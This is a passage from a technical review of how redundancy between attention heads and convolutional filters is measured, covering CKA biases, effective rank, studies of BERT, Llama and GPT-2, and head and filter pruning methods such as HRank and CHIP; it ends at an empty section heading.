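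Suppose that each output of two unrelated 64-dimensional heads has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one token later, 0.81 two tokens later, and so on. For estimating the overlap between the heads, n such tokens are worth only

n × (1 − 0.9²) / (1 + 0.9²) ≈ 0.105n

independent ones. A sample of 1,000 tokens is equivalent to about 105, and the floor of ordinary CKA rises from 0.06 to 0.38. Debiasing hardly helps, reducing it only to about 0.35. It removes the comparison of each token with itself, but a token is also similar to its neighbours in both heads, and those comparisons remain.

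One response is pooling, which averages all the tokens of a text into a single row. Rows from different texts are closer to independent, but averaging also changes what CKA measures. Suppose two heads have one output each, and 10% of the variance in each output comes from a shared component that stays constant within a text, such as its topic. The other 90% is unrelated between the heads and varies independently from token to token. The correlation between the heads is 0.1, so their CKA is 0.01. Averaging over 100 tokens leaves the shared variance at 0.1 but cuts the rest from 0.9 to 0.009. The correlation rises to 0.1/0.109, or 0.92, and CKA rises to 0.84.

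Pooling suits questions about whole texts, but it can make heads that process individual tokens differently look like duplicates. Haggi-Mani and Rish kept every token as a separate row to avoid an averaging artefact they had found in earlier work. A compromise is to take one random token from each of many texts, which keeps token-level variation without filling the sample with near-copies.

### Extreme tokens

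A single token can determine most of the score. Suppose two unrelated heads each produce 64-dimensional outputs on 1,000 tokens, with variance 1 in each dimension. A typical output vector then has a squared length of 64. If one token's output is eleven times longer than usual in both heads, its squared length is 64 × 121 = 7,744, and the token contributes 7,744², or about 60 million, to the numerator of CKA. Everything else contributes about 4 million. The denominator is about 143 million, so CKA is 0.45. The two heads' outputs for that token need not point in similar directions, because CKA ignores rotations.

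An extreme token that appears in only one of two heads lowers their CKA rather than raising it. If the heads are identical except that one token's vector is eleven times longer than usual in one of them, their CKA drops from 1 to 0.69.

| Length of the token's output, relative to usual | Unrelated heads, extreme in both | Identical heads, extreme in one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
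| 8 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved how far the score between two copies can fall. They leave a share ρ of the points in place, with ρ at most one half, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

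ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the fixed points' average ÷ average squared length of all points) × √(participation ratio)

CKA ignores shifts, so moving all the points but one has the same effect on it as moving that one point the other way. With 1,000 tokens, a participation ratio of 64 and one moved token that started at a typical distance from the mean, CKA between the original and altered representations approaches (1/999) × 1 × √64, or 0.008, as the move gets larger. The move may leave the next layer's output unchanged, because that layer's weights can be zero along the direction of the move.

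Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer's outputs for 10,000 training images from a trained image network and shifted those for a group of images in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted outputs quickly fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image could also lower CKA a great deal, but only over a much larger distance. They also retrained a network to produce high CKA between all its layers while keeping its predictions the same, and accuracy changed only from 85.9% to 85.5%. The retraining raised CKA by pushing a set of images from one class far away from the rest, although it had not been instructed to use this method.

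Extreme inputs also arise in ordinary training. Very deep or wide image networks contain long runs of layers with high CKA, called block structure. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced it to a small group of images that produce very large outputs in all these layers. In one network the images had blue backgrounds, and in another, trained from a different random start, they had white ones. Plain blue images produced even larger outputs in the first network. Leaving out the 10% of images with the strongest effect removed the block structure in all three networks examined, and in one network leaving out 1% was enough.

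These results come from the debiased estimator, which does not remove every effect of extreme inputs. It does protect against a single extreme token shared by two unrelated heads, because that token affects the numerator almost entirely through the diagonal, which the estimator leaves out. In the example above, debiased CKA stays close to 0. But if there are two such tokens and their outputs point the same way within each head, the off-diagonal entry that compares them is also huge in both tables, and debiased CKA is about 0.56. The blue-background images were numerous and their outputs pointed in similar directions, so leaving out the diagonal could not remove their effect.

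Nguyen and colleagues studied whole layers of image networks, so their work does not establish that trained attention heads have tokens with unusually long output vectors. The attention formula suggests that the first token of a text could be one. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value vector. If a later token spreads its attention evenly over 121 tokens with uncorrelated values of equal size, its output is one-eleventh (1/√121) as long. Many models start every text with the same marker, so these long outputs would recur in every text and point the same way. A model may counteract this by learning a small value vector for the marker, and a head that attends mostly to one token at a time has no such imbalance. Plotting each head's output lengths would show whether a given layer is affected.

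A measure based on rankings limits the influence of extreme tokens. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose taking three tokens at a time and checking whether the first is closer to the second than to the third. Their score is the share of triplets with the same result in both sets of outputs. Changing one token out of 1,000 can alter the score by at most 0.003. For unrelated outputs without ties, the expected score is one half regardless of the number of tokens or columns, though the proof assumes that the tokens are independent. But distance rankings do not show how much of one head's output a linear map could rebuild from another's.

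### Noise between identical heads

In a trained network, "noise" can mean rounding errors from low-precision arithmetic or activity that no later layer uses. If this unused activity is unrelated between heads, it has the same effect on CKA as random numbers.

Suppose two heads carry the same signal in every column, and each adds independent noise with s times the signal's variance. With many tokens, their CKA is 1/(1 + s)². It falls from 1 without noise to 0.44 when the noise has half the signal's variance, and to 0.25 when the two variances are equal.

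Noise in only one of the two heads is enough to lower CKA, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* shows for strong noise in extra columns. With such noise, CKA falls to about √(k/n) or less, where k is the number of patterns the heads share and n is the number of tokens in the sample. For example, if one head has eight equal patterns and the other has the same eight plus 56 columns of noise, CKA is 0.35 when the noise has the same variance as the patterns and 0.09 when it has four times the variance.

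A linear map can still predict the clean head perfectly from the noisy one, because the noisy head contains the same eight patterns and the map can ignore the other columns. Predicting the noisy head from the clean one fails. This asymmetry shows which head could be dropped, whereas CKA gives one low score for the pair. *Contravariance Theory* proves that linear CKA tends to zero for some pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function.

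### Effective rank

The number of tokens limits effective rank, because a centred matrix with n rows has a rank of at most n − 1. A head recorded on 50 tokens therefore cannot have an effective rank above 49, even if it uses all 64 of its dimensions.

The estimate is also too low well above that point. If the true variances are all equal, chance correlations still make some directions of the sample look stronger than others. From the same sums as in the CKA derivation, the participation ratio of squared singular values is about

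dn / (d + n + 1)

For a head with 64 equal directions, this gives a participation ratio of 39 on 100 tokens, 60 on 1,000 and 63.6 on 10,000. The error is worse for a whole layer. Placing 32 such heads side by side gives 2,048 columns, and 2,000 tokens would then give a participation ratio of about 1,010, roughly half the true value. Correlation between neighbouring tokens lowers the estimate further. At a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 tokens give 40 for a single head, about the same as 100 independent tokens.

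Noise raises effective rank because it adds a little variance in every direction. Suppose a head's outputs have one singular value of 100 and 63 singular values of 1, and the 63 small values are noise. The head then has one real direction, which holds 10,000/10,063 of the variance, or 99.4%. Roy and Vetterli's definition uses each direction's share of the sum of singular values, which is only 100/163 for the large one, so the effective rank is 9.7. Using squared singular values instead gives 1.07.

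The inflation grows with the width of the head. A head with 128 outputs has 127 small singular values instead of 63, which raises the effective rank to 30, although the large direction still holds 98.7% of the variance. The effective rank rises from 15% to 23% of the available dimensions. An architecture with wider heads could therefore appear less redundant than one with narrower heads, even if each head in both does only one thing. Recording more tokens does not solve this, because the singular values of signal and noise both grow with the square root of the number of tokens.

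Squaring the singular values reduces the effect of noise but increases that of extreme tokens. In a head with 64 equal directions on 1,000 tokens, one token vector eleven times the usual length lowers the participation ratio from 60 to 36. The effective rank, computed from the entropy of the unsquared singular values, falls by only about one. Reporting both measures helps separate the effects of noise and extreme tokens. A large gap between the two measures means one or a few directions dominate, and checking individual tokens then shows whether many tokens or only a few are responsible.

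### Checks

Shuffling one head's rows while leaving the other's in place shows what CKA would be without any real relationship. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance scores to compare with the measured one. *Centered Kernel Distance* recommends a test of this kind near zero, where the usual method of resampling the data is unreliable. The shuffle should move whole texts, not single tokens. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, shuffling single tokens would give a chance score of only about 0.04, so a score of 0.38 between unrelated heads would look like strong overlap. Swapping texts of equal length also keeps tokens matched by position, so the chance score still includes any similarity due only to position.

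Shuffling each column separately changes effective rank because it destroys the correlations between columns. The result is the effective rank that unrelated outputs with the same column variances would have on the same number of tokens, which is a more realistic ceiling than the number of columns. Shuffling whole rows preserves the correlations, so it leaves effective rank unchanged.

Heads with random weights can have similar outputs because they receive the same input. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding strong noise to all the weights of an image network, then compared their first layers. Their CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it adapted to new images. The test used only 20 images, so small-sample bias probably contributed. But the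 problem persisted on a standard test set of 10,000 images, where CKA in the third and fourth blocks of layers was no higher between networks trained on different image collections than between pairs of random networks. Davari and colleagues likewise found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a trained and an untrained network, though the two networks' filters looked completely different.

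Cui and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from each Gram matrix the part that the Gram matrix of the inputs predicts. In the test on 20 images, the correction lowered the score of the random networks to 0.43 and that of the trained pair to 0.72. The correction makes sense for testing whether two networks have learned the same thing, but it can remove too much when measuring redundancy inside one network, since two heads that both copy the input do duplicate each other. Comparison with an untrained network tests whether training created the overlap, but not whether the overlap exists. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* used the comparison this way and found that heads' keys became predictable from one another only during training.

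Recomputing CKA on more tokens helps show whether two heads overlap. If they are unrelated, ordinary CKA falls by nearly half with each doubling of a large sample, from 0.11 on 500 independent tokens to 0.06 on 1,000. If they overlap, it levels off above zero. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) applied this check to whole image models and found that linear CKA had settled by 10,000 images, while CKA with a narrow-bandwidth Gaussian kernel needed 30,000. Additional tokens should come from new texts, because longer passages add fewer independent samples. The check cannot detect noise, or extreme tokens that recur in every text, since neither becomes rarer as the sample grows.

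**Removing extreme tokens.** The researcher ranks the tokens by the length of their output vectors and recalculates both measures without the top 1% and then the top 10%, the shares that Nguyen and colleagues used. In the worked example, dropping a single token lowers CKA from 0.45 to 0.06. A large drop shows that the similarity between heads does not extend to the remaining tokens, though it may be real for the removed ones. Such similarity can also be unnecessary for generalisation. When Nguyen and colleagues eliminated block structure by penalising dominant principal components during training, the networks generalised just as well.

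## What has been measured in trained models

In some studies of trained models, a few attention heads are enough to reconstruct most of another head, while in others the heads in a layer are almost as distinct as they can be. Both results can hold for the same model because the studies measure different parts of a head and different kinds of redundancy.

### Attention patterns

Early work compared attention patterns, the tables of weights that record how much each token attends to every other token. *On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared all 144 heads of BERT-base (12 layers of 12 heads) on up to 1,000 examples from each of eight language tasks. Of the seven distance measures it used, four compare the weights one token at a time and average the results, while three compare whole patterns, treating each token's row of weights as one observation.

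Heads in the same or neighbouring layers tended to have more similar attention patterns than heads far apart. Measures that compared the patterns token by token split the layers into three clusters (the first four, the middle six and the last two), while measures that compared whole patterns put the middle ten layers close together.

The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always to the next, their weights never fall on the same token, so the token-by-token distance between them is as large as possible. Distance correlation, one of the whole-pattern measures, is instead based on the distances between rows within each head. In both heads every token has its own target, so all the rows are equally far apart and the measure gives a distance of 0. Linear CKA between the two patterns would be 1, even though neither head could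 do the other's job.

Token-by-token measures can mislead too. Suppose two heads each give 0.7 of every token's attention to the marker that separates BERT's sentences, and each gives the other 0.3 to a different word. The cosine between their weights is 0.84. But if the marker's value vector is close to zero, the heads' outputs may have nothing in common. Bian and colleagues suspect that such markers explain why the layout of similar and dissimilar heads hardly changed when they fed BERT random tokens instead of sentences. The layout also changed little after fine-tuning, which moved the distances between heads on one task by an average of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

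The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Bian and colleagues trained BERT models with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. As dropout increased, heads became steadily more alike when measured by distance correlation, but less alike over much of the range between 0.2 and 0.7 when measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares attention token by token. The average Jensen–Shannon distance stayed at roughly 0.56 to 0.61 throughout, so a typical pair of heads was far from identical. On this scale, 0 means identical attention weights and 1 means no attended token in common.

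Bhojanapalli and colleagues matched heads between layers of BERT using a simpler similarity measure, which is 1 minus half the total absolute difference between two heads' attention weights, averaged over tokens and 10,000 examples. They found that similarity was highest between neighbouring layers, and higher in an image transformer than in two BERT models. Because they report the best match in the other layer, a high figure means that at least one head there is similar, not that the average pair is.

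They also argued that the similarity comes from training, and supported this with a lemma about random heads. It concerns two heads whose query and key matrices are independent and random with mean zero. If a and b are their scores for the same pair of tokens before the softmax, the average of (a − b)² is the average of a², plus the average of b², minus twice the average of ab. The last average is zero, so the result is twice the average of a², the same as for any two unrelated numbers of that size.

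The lemma stops before the softmax, however, and the similarity measure is applied after it. If the scores are small, the softmax gives nearly equal weight to every token in both heads, however unrelated the scores are. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation s and many tokens, the expected similarity between two random heads is 1 − erf(s/2), where erf is the error function:

| Standard deviation of the scores | Similarity of two random heads |
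|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.16 |

BERT's weights usually start with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the 24-layer model, this gives attention scores with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so untrained heads should already have a similarity of nearly 0.8, about the same as the best matches after training. A similarity of 0.8 can therefore mean that two heads pick out the same tokens or that neither picks out any. *Mind the Gap* (2024) analyses the untrained case using the eigenvalues of the attention matrix. One eigenvalue is always 1, because each token's attention weights add up to 1. With random weights, the others shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so the matrix does little besides plain averaging.

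The experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues are more convincing than the lemma. They trained one six-layer BERT on Wikipedia and another on random data. The Wikipedia model's heads were more similar to one another than the other model's, when tested on either Wikipedia or random data. Structure in the training data therefore increases the similarity, although a model trained on random data is different from an untrained one.

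They then trained a 24-layer BERT from scratch with 12 layers reusing attention patterns from earlier layers. Its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 87.75%, against 87.97% for the ordinary model. But removing attention from 12 layers altogether still gave 87.3%, so the accuracy of the reuse model is little evidence of how similar the patterns were.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small designs of left-to-right language models, with up to 12 layers, each from several random starts. They compared heads within each layer by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on a set of prompts. Heads were most distinct in the middle layers and most alike in the early and late layers. This partly agrees with the whole-pattern measurements in BERT, where heads of the same layer were most alike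 in the first and last layers.

The middle-layer heads were also the least reproducible. In an eight-layer model, the cosine similarity between a head's attention pattern and its best match in another training run averaged about 0.70 in layer 5 and 1.0 in layer 1. These cosines are always above zero because the first token can attend only to itself, which gives every head the same first row of weights. If heads attend evenly, that row makes up 44% of the pattern's squared length on a five-token prompt and 22% on a fifty-token one. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found less agreement between runs on longer prompts.

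### Rebuilding one head from others

The studies of attention patterns measure overlap between pairs of heads. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* also tests whether several heads together predict another head's keys, queries and values. The researchers recorded these vectors on 150 web texts, about 30,000 tokens. They used least squares to predict each head's vectors from one other head at a time, in the same or an earlier layer, and then from the best individual predictors together.

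For keys in Llama 3.1 8B, three heads explained 71% of the variance on average, close to the 76% for five. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figure was often above 85%. Queries and values also became more predictable as the number of heads grew, both in this model and in Falcon3-10B and OLMo-2-7B. For Qwen3-32B, the main evidence is the memory-saving test, in which average accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points.

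The figure for a single head is less certain, because the paper gives the median as 57% in one place and about 50% in another. Comparing either number with 76% exaggerates the benefit of combining heads, because the median covers all pairs while the five heads are the best individual predictors. A different five could do better, though, because the best individual predictors may duplicate one another.

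The comparison with an untrained model is the most direct in this literature. In the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, one head explained more than 10% of another in fewer than 5% of pairs, and the average was below 5%. This is roughly what simple geometry would give. Each head reads 128 directions of a 4,096-dimensional vector, so if the vectors vary equally in all directions, a random head should explain 128/4,096, or about 3%, of another. Five random heads should explain about 16%, which is the fair baseline for the 76%. The paper also proves a lower bound on the prediction error for random heads, but the bound is loose and guarantees only that one head explains no more than about half of another.

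An untrained model, however, has both random head weights and token vectors that training has not shaped. If a trained layer's token vectors varied along only 100 directions, a head with 128 random outputs would capture everything in them. Any such head's output could then be rebuilt exactly from any other's, even if training had never aligned their weights. Applying random heads to a trained model's token vectors would help show whether the redundancy comes from the heads' trained weights or from the token vectors.

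The weights suggest that alignment is at least part of the answer. For each layer of OLMo-2, the researchers added up the ranks of the heads' key matrices and subtracted the rank of the single matrix formed by placing them side by side. If two heads read two directions each but only three between them, the result is 1. Early in training, the heads of a layer shared fewer than five directions. The number grew throughout training, fastest for keys, more slowly for queries and hardly at all for values. Small changes can alter an exact rank, as earlier examples showed, so the size of this overlap depends on the threshold the researchers used to separate small from zero.

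In the same checkpoints, most heads at first had their best predictor in another layer, but by 50,000 to 100,000 training steps most had it in their own. When every prediction is poor, the best predictor is nearly arbitrary and will usually be in another layer, because most candidates are. The early result may therefore mean little, but the same reasoning cannot explain the later one.

Rebuilt heads are not always good substitutes. Rebuilding half the keys in Llama 3.1 8B lowered average accuracy on six maths tests from 36.8% to 34.8%, and rebuilding half the values lowered it to 32.5%. The measured dependence between heads also partly reflects the kind of text used, not only the heads themselves. The model solved 58% of the programming problems in HumanEval with its full memory, 40% with predictions fitted to programming problems, and 13% with predictions fitted to psychology questions.

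### How distinct the heads' weights are

Even heads with identical keys can attend to different tokens if their queries differ. O'Neill and colleagues therefore count distinct heads by the effective rank of the similarities between query-key products, as described earlier. This measures overlap across a layer. Besides the two extremes described earlier, separate keys and values for every head and one set for all, they tested three compromises. The results for models of 2.5 billion parameters with 18 heads per layer are:

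| Design | Memory for keys and values | Distinct heads, uncentred | Distinct heads, centred, as a share of the maximum | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate set for every head | 100% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 2.389 |
| Shared set with small corrections for each head | 48% | 98.3% | 99.0% | 2.376 |
| Six sets, each for three heads | 33% | 95.4% | 97.1% | 2.397 |
| Compressed vector shared by all heads | 8% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 2.392 |
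| One set for all heads | 6% | 86.2% | 96.4% | 2.408 |

The design that O'Neill and colleagues propose, in the second row, has the lowest loss, meaning it makes the best predictions. The compressed design predicts text better than the one with six sets, although its heads are less distinct.

These percentages are compatible with the finding that five heads can rebuild most of another's keys, because the two studies measure different things. Each query-key product here has 2,304 × 2,304 entries, about 5.3 million, and two tables that large are nearly perpendicular unless their entries are correlated. If the weights were independent and random, the typical cosine between two heads' products would be about 0.0004. If the heads shared one key matrix and had random queries, it would still be only about 0.002, even though each head's keys would be perfectly predictable from any other's.

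That calculation also provides an untrained baseline, which the comparison of finished models lacks. Untrained heads would score close to 100% in both the first design and the last, so sharing alone doesn't explain the 86.2% for a single shared set. If all pairs of heads were equally similar, that score would correspond to a cosine of about 0.17, compared with 0.04 for separate sets. Unrelated queries would leave almost no common component, so training must have made the queries partly alike. This complicates the view of O'Neill and colleagues that queries diversify to compensate for shared keys.

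In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Learning Dynamics*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained three versions of a 130-million-parameter language model on 2.2 billion tokens. One used standard attention. The other two used latent attention, which compresses the information for keys before using it. One of these encoded word order before the compression, while the other, the decoupled version, kept word order in a separate part that all heads share.

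One study multiplied the query weights of a whole layer by its key weights and examined the spectrum of the product. It measured stable rank, the sum of the spectrum divided by its largest value, and counted "spikes", values larger than a random matrix should produce. Neither quantity separates low dimension within heads from overlap between heads.

| Version | Stable rank | Share of the spectrum in spikes | Perplexity |
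|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | about 12 | nearly 70% | 26.89 |
| Latent, order encoded before compression | about 45 | nearly 70% | 27.72 |
| Latent, decoupled | about 5 | below 30% | 26.86 |

The decoupled version looks the least redundant by spikes and the most redundant by stable rank. The version with the highest stable rank predicted text worst. Jha and Reagen attribute the decoupled version's low stable rank partly to its smaller matrices, so the three ranks aren't strictly comparable. The stable rank of 45 is also puzzling, because they give the compressed width as 32, and a product that passes through 32 dimensions cannot have a stable rank above 32. One of the two numbers must be wrong or describe something else.

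The limit for spikes is also approximate. It comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes a random matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Queries and keys have different matrices, and the product of two independent random matrices has a different limit. The product of the query and key matrices also contains entries that pair one head's queries with another head's keys, and the model never uses these pairs when it computes attention.

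### Heads with known jobs

Researchers can test a similarity measure by checking whether it recovers relationships they already know. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* does this with a task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified which heads in GPT-2 small help to produce "Mary" and sorted them into classes by function. Heads in the same class should have similar weights if they do similar work.

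The paper's own measure, the projection kernel, compares the directions that two heads' weights span. It sums the squared cosines of the angles between them, giving every direction equal weight. In GPT-2 small, where each head spans 64 directions out of 768, the score ranges from 0 to 64, and two random heads would score about 5.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Squared CCA uses the same calculation on outputs instead of weights. The paper compares the projection kernel with linear CKA and with the composition score, an older measure that gives more weight to strong directions.

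Each figure below is the probability that a random pair of heads from the same class scores higher than a random pair that does not share a class, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Linear CKA on weights is barely better than guessing in two of the three models. A likely reason is the arbitrary pairing of internal dimensions described earlier, so the result is evidence against using CKA on weights but does not show how well it would work on outputs. Even the projection kernel is unreliable. Most of the pairs it scores highly in GPT-2 small are false positives, because pairs from the same class are so rare.

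In GPT-2 small, the paper also scored pairs in which an earlier head's output feeds a later head's queries, keys or values. A high score for such a pair means that the earlier head can pass information to the later one, which is communication rather than redundancy. Across all 9,504 pairs, the projection kernel and the composition score gave similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations dropped to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop comes from the selection, since a pair that scores low on one measure is included only if it scores high on the other. But a researcher would examine these pairs first, and would be led to different heads depending on the measure used.

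### Random and untrained baselines

The studies of heads use baselines that answer different questions.

| Study | What it compares | Kind of redundancy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | Attention patterns | Pairwise overlap | Trained model on random tokens |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Attention patterns | Pairwise overlap | Model trained on random data |
| Bali and colleagues | Attention patterns | Pairwise overlap | Other training runs |
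| *Linear Predictability* | Keys, queries and values | Pairwise overlap and joint dependence | Untrained model and earlier checkpoints |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Query-key weights | Overlap across a layer | Other trained designs |
| Jha and Reagen | Query-key weights of a whole layer | Internal low dimension and overlap together | Theoretical limit for random matrices |
| *Projection Kernel* | Directions spanned by weights | Pairwise overlap | Random directions |

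Running a trained model on random tokens tests whether the overlap depends on meaningful text, but not whether training created it, since the weights are still the trained ones. Comparison with a model trained on random data separates the effect of the data from the effect of training in general. The untrained model is the relevant baseline for the claim that training makes heads redundant, and the result depends on the measure. With training, keys go from nearly unpredictable to largely predictable. Attention patterns may start out similar, because untrained heads attend to everything, and could become less similar as heads learn to pick out particular tokens.

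The table contains no CKA or effective rank measurements of the heads' final outputs, so it does not show how similar those outputs are.

### Filters and experts

Nanda and colleagues' result on ResNet50 is relevant to joint dependence among convolutional filters. They found that a random tenth of the neurons in the second-to-last layer was enough to keep 90% of the accuracy on CIFAR10. Each of these neurons is the output of one filter averaged over the image, so this was also a random tenth of the filters. But two filters that respond in different places can have identical averages, so filters may look more redundant after averaging than they are at each image position.

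Pairwise averages are also hard to interpret in wide layers. In a layer of 256 filters with a mean off-diagonal CKA of 0.05, the participation ratio of the correlation matrix is 256/(1 + 255 × 0.05), or 18.6. Most of the layer's variation lies in a small number of directions, even though a typical pair of filters has little in common.

In *Function Over Form*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the overlap between experts in mixture-of-experts models by training them under several rules for assigning tokens to experts. The models had 128 experts per layer, and overlap was measured as CKA between the experts' outputs on the same inputs. A rule that only balanced the load left the most overlap in the early layers. A rule that pushed the routing weights of different experts apart left the least there, but it distributed tokens very unevenly, and its model had the highest perplexity of the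 six trained at that size. The differences in perplexity were small, with all six models between 8.443 and 8.466.

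## Whether the measures predict which units can be removed

The most direct test of a redundancy measure is to remove the units it marks as redundant and see how much worse the network performs. Researchers have removed heads and filters for years, mostly to make models smaller, and agree that trained networks can work without many of them. It is less clear whether low rank identifies the right ones to remove. One well-known method removes filters with low-rank outputs, but a study of a recent language model found that its low-rank heads were the essential ones.

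### Removing attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of one head at a time to zero in a trained English–French translation model. This changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only eight of the encoder's 96 heads, and for four of those eight, quality improved.

To remove many heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads in the model by sensitivity, an estimate of how much the model's error would change if a head's output shrank slightly. They computed it by taking the absolute value of the inner product of the head's output with the gradient of the error, averaged over many examples. When they removed the least sensitive heads first, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and a BERT model about 40%, before performance fell sharply. Ranking the heads by the measured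 effect of removing each one alone gave worse results.

They also reduced single layers of BERT to their best head, and the loss was not statistically significant in any layer. Each test removed only 11 of the model's 144 heads. In the translation model, some layers needed several heads. The largest loss, 13.6 points of BLEU, came from keeping only the best head in the last layer that connects the encoder to the decoder. BLEU is a 100-point measure of translation quality, and the full model scored 36.

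Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a larger share of heads by continuing to train the network during pruning. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and added a penalty for the expected number of open gates. Training pushed almost every gate fully open or fully shut. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. The last heads to be removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

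Michel and colleagues also pruned the encoder's heads separately, without retraining. With 20% of the heads left, the score fell by about 6 points, to around 30. Voita and colleagues, who did retrain, kept 21% and the score barely fell. Retraining lets the remaining heads compensate for the removed ones, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the models and languages also differ. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that it could not also compensate.

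Neither study chose heads by effective rank or CKA. For rank, the longest record is in image networks.

### Filters with low-rank feature maps

Lin, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *HRank*, proposed removing the filters whose feature maps have the lowest rank. A feature map is a filter's response to one image, arranged as a grid with one number per position. For each filter, Lin and colleagues computed the ordinary matrix rank of this grid and averaged it over 500 images. They then removed the filters with the lowest averages and fine-tuned the network, which means training it further.

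The argument for removing filters with low-rank maps assumes that a higher-rank map contains more information. The proof offered for this splits a map of rank r into a part of lower rank and a remainder, and calls the remainder additional information. The split is valid, but it doesn't show that the remainder helps the network classify images. A map of pure noise, for example, nearly always has full rank. Rank also depends on how a pattern lines up with the pixel grid. In a 4 × 4 map, a bright vertical line has a rank of 1, while a diagonal line of four equally bright pixels has a rank of 4.

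The experiments give the premise some support. Lin and colleagues halved the computation of a 56-layer image network by removing the filters whose maps had the lowest rank, and the network reached 93.17% accuracy on CIFAR10. Removing the same number of filters at random gave a lower accuracy, and removing those with the highest rank gave the lowest. Part of this difference may come from filters that rarely respond to anything. After ReLU, most of their maps are entirely zero and have a rank of 0, so the method will find these filters whether or not rank measures information in the others.

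Later comparisons cast doubt on how much the criterion contributes. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, returned to one of the simplest methods, which removes the filters with the smallest weights, and gave it a better fine-tuning schedule. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, chose at random how many filters to remove from each layer, tried 100 such choices and kept the best. Within each layer they still used a simple criterion to pick the filters. The results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, are:

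| Method | Computation left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HRank | 56% | 74.98% |
| Smallest weights, better fine-tuning | 43% | 75.24% |
| Random number per layer | 49% | 75.13% |

Both simpler methods removed more computation and ended with slightly higher accuracy. Li and colleagues also counted 480 rounds of fine-tuning for HRank, against 120 for their own method. They compared six other criteria under the same conditions and found no consistent winner. On ResNet50, accuracy differed by 0.44 percentage points across the six, less than the 0.75 points gained by extending fine-tuning from 25 rounds to 100. These results show that good accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence for the criterion that chose the filters, but they do not refute HRank's criterion, which was not among the six.

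A better test compares a criterion with the damage each removal does before any retraining. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) ranked feature maps by each criterion and by this damage, then correlated the rankings. A gradient-based criterion, equivalent to the sensitivity score that Michel and colleagues later used for heads, agreed best with the damage. It has an advantage over the rank of a unit's output because it takes into account how the rest of the network uses that output.

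HRank also ignores the other filters, so if two filters produce identical full-rank maps, it keeps both. In *CHIP*, Sui, Yin and colleagues (2021) instead scored each filter against the rest of its layer. They flattened each filter's map into one row of a matrix for the whole layer, then measured how much the sum of the matrix's singular values fell when they set that filter's row to zero. A filter that the others can largely reconstruct gets a low score. They first considered using the fall in ordinary rank, but in a layer of ResNet50 it was almost the same whichever filter they removed.

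Sui and colleagues reached 76.30% accuracy after removing about 45% of ResNet50's computation, compared with 74.98% for HRank at a similar reduction. This fits the idea that a filter's dependence on other filters predicts whether it can be removed better than its own rank does. But Sui and colleagues began fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.1, ten times HRank's, and Wang and colleagues identify larger learning rates as a major cause of better results in pruning studies. Part of the gain may therefore come from the learning rate rather than the criterion.

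The two kinds of criterion select different filters. *Filter Pruning based on Information Capacity and Independence* (2023) gives an example from one layer. A score for the information in each map picked filters 9 and 17, whose maps were vague, while a score for independence picked filters 49 and 60, which resembled six others.

### High-rank memories in Qwen3-Next

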